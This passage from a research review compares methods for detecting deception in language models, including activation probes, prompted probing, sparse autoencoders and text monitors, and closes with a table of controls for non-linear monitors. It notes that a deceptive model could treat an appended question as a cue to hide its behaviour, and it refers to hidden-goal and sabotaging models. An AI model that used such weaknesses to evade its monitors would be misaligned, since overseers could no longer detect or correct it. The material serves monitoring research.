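A direct comparison should also show whether the two monitors catch different examples. Suppose a text monitor catches 60 of 100 lies and a probe catches 50. The probe adds nothing if the text monitor also caught all 50, but if the text monitor missed 30 of them, the two together catch 90. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, therefore judge a deception probe by how much it improves monitoring. Their poster describes a comparison of eight monitoring methods that tested the Apollo probes against a capable black-box monitor.

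In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared probing and prompting on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested how well each method detected harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. For the prompting baseline, they asked GPT-4o about each passage and subtracted its score for "No" from its score for "Yes". For prompted probing, they appended the same kind of question but applied a trained linear probe to the last activation. Their non-linear alternative used a sparse autoencoder without any question. They took each feature's maximum over the tokens, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

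Prompted probing was generally the best method with few labelled examples. With more data, the sparse autoencoder did about as well, and both could outperform the prompting baseline. The probes had their largest advantage in detecting wrong factual answers. Of the four tasks, this is the closest to lie detection, but it concerns mistakes more than deception. The researchers used only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

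To measure transfer, Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test between single messages and conversations. For a given score on familiar data, prompted probing did at least as well on unfamiliar data as an ordinary linear probe. Probes trained on sparse autoencoder features did worse than the ordinary probe in two of four comparisons. Prompted probing was therefore the best method overall. It uses a linear probe and leaves the non-linear computation to the model, as with the follow-up questions described earlier.

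Combining GPT-4o's own answer with the prompted probe's score worked barely better than using the stronger of the two alone. This is unsurprising, since both drew on the same model's computation on the same question. McKenzie et al. and Cunningham et al. had more success combining a probe with a separate language model.

The prompting baseline in this study was weak, because GPT-4o could not reason before answering and the researchers put little effort into its instructions. They also mention, without giving figures, that a much smaller moderation model fine-tuned on a larger dataset matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. With enough labels, reading the text was apparently sufficient for these harmful-content tasks. On misaligned models, prompted probing is also riskier than probing only the activations from the original run, because a deceptive model could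 treat the appended question as a signal to hide its behaviour.

EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of work for a lie-detection competition, is more favourable to text monitors. A small trusted language model detected most forms of deception by much larger models and had almost reached the maximum score on one of the two validation sets when the competition began. The method used the trusted model's knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect model's. This works if both models have the relevant information, but not if the lie concerns information that only the suspect model has, such as its own goal. The white-box probes worked fairly well in single scenarios, but outside their training data they responded to signals unrelated to the conversation.

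### Controls for a non-linear monitor

A claim that a non-linear monitor detects hidden misbehaviour needs evidence that non-linearity helps and that the monitor detects more than the text reveals. An MLP can beat a linear probe because it is better at reconstructing information already in the transcript. A linear probe can also beat a text monitor, in which case activations are useful but non-linearity is unnecessary.

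| Control | Explanation it tests | Where researchers applied it |
|---|---|---|
| A linear monitor with the same tokens, layers and tuning effort | The gain comes from extra input or better tuning | *Telling FIBS* matched the input for its linear and MLP probes, but not for its span-wise probes |
| A text classifier trained for the same task | The monitor reconstructs the transcript | Cunningham and colleagues, for misuse |
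| Scores from the model's output probabilities | The monitor recovers what the model's output already reveals | *Telling FIBS*, Oldfield and colleagues, Tillman and Mossing |
| Honest and deceptive examples from the same model | The monitor recognises which model wrote the text | Lin and colleagues |
| Honest and deceptive examples with the same prompt | The monitor detects an instruction | Von Klinski and colleagues |
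| The same model run on an altered transcript | The original activations are unnecessary | Oldfield and colleagues |
| Another model trained to make the same predictions | Access to the model's own internal state is unnecessary | *Would this change your answer?* |

The text classifier should have the same labels and as much tuning as the probe. It should be at least as capable as the monitored model, or it may fail because the task is too hard for it. Fine-tuning a second copy of the monitored model on plain transcripts would meet both conditions, although it would take much more compute than training a probe.

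*Telling FIBS* comes closest to meeting these requirements for a model's own misbehaviour. But its non-linear probes hardly beat the linear ones on the hidden-goal organisms, where the text contains the least evidence. Their gains were larger on some sabotaging agents, but there was no text classifier trained on the same labels for comparison, so those gains do not show that the extra flexibility detected anything a text classifier would miss.
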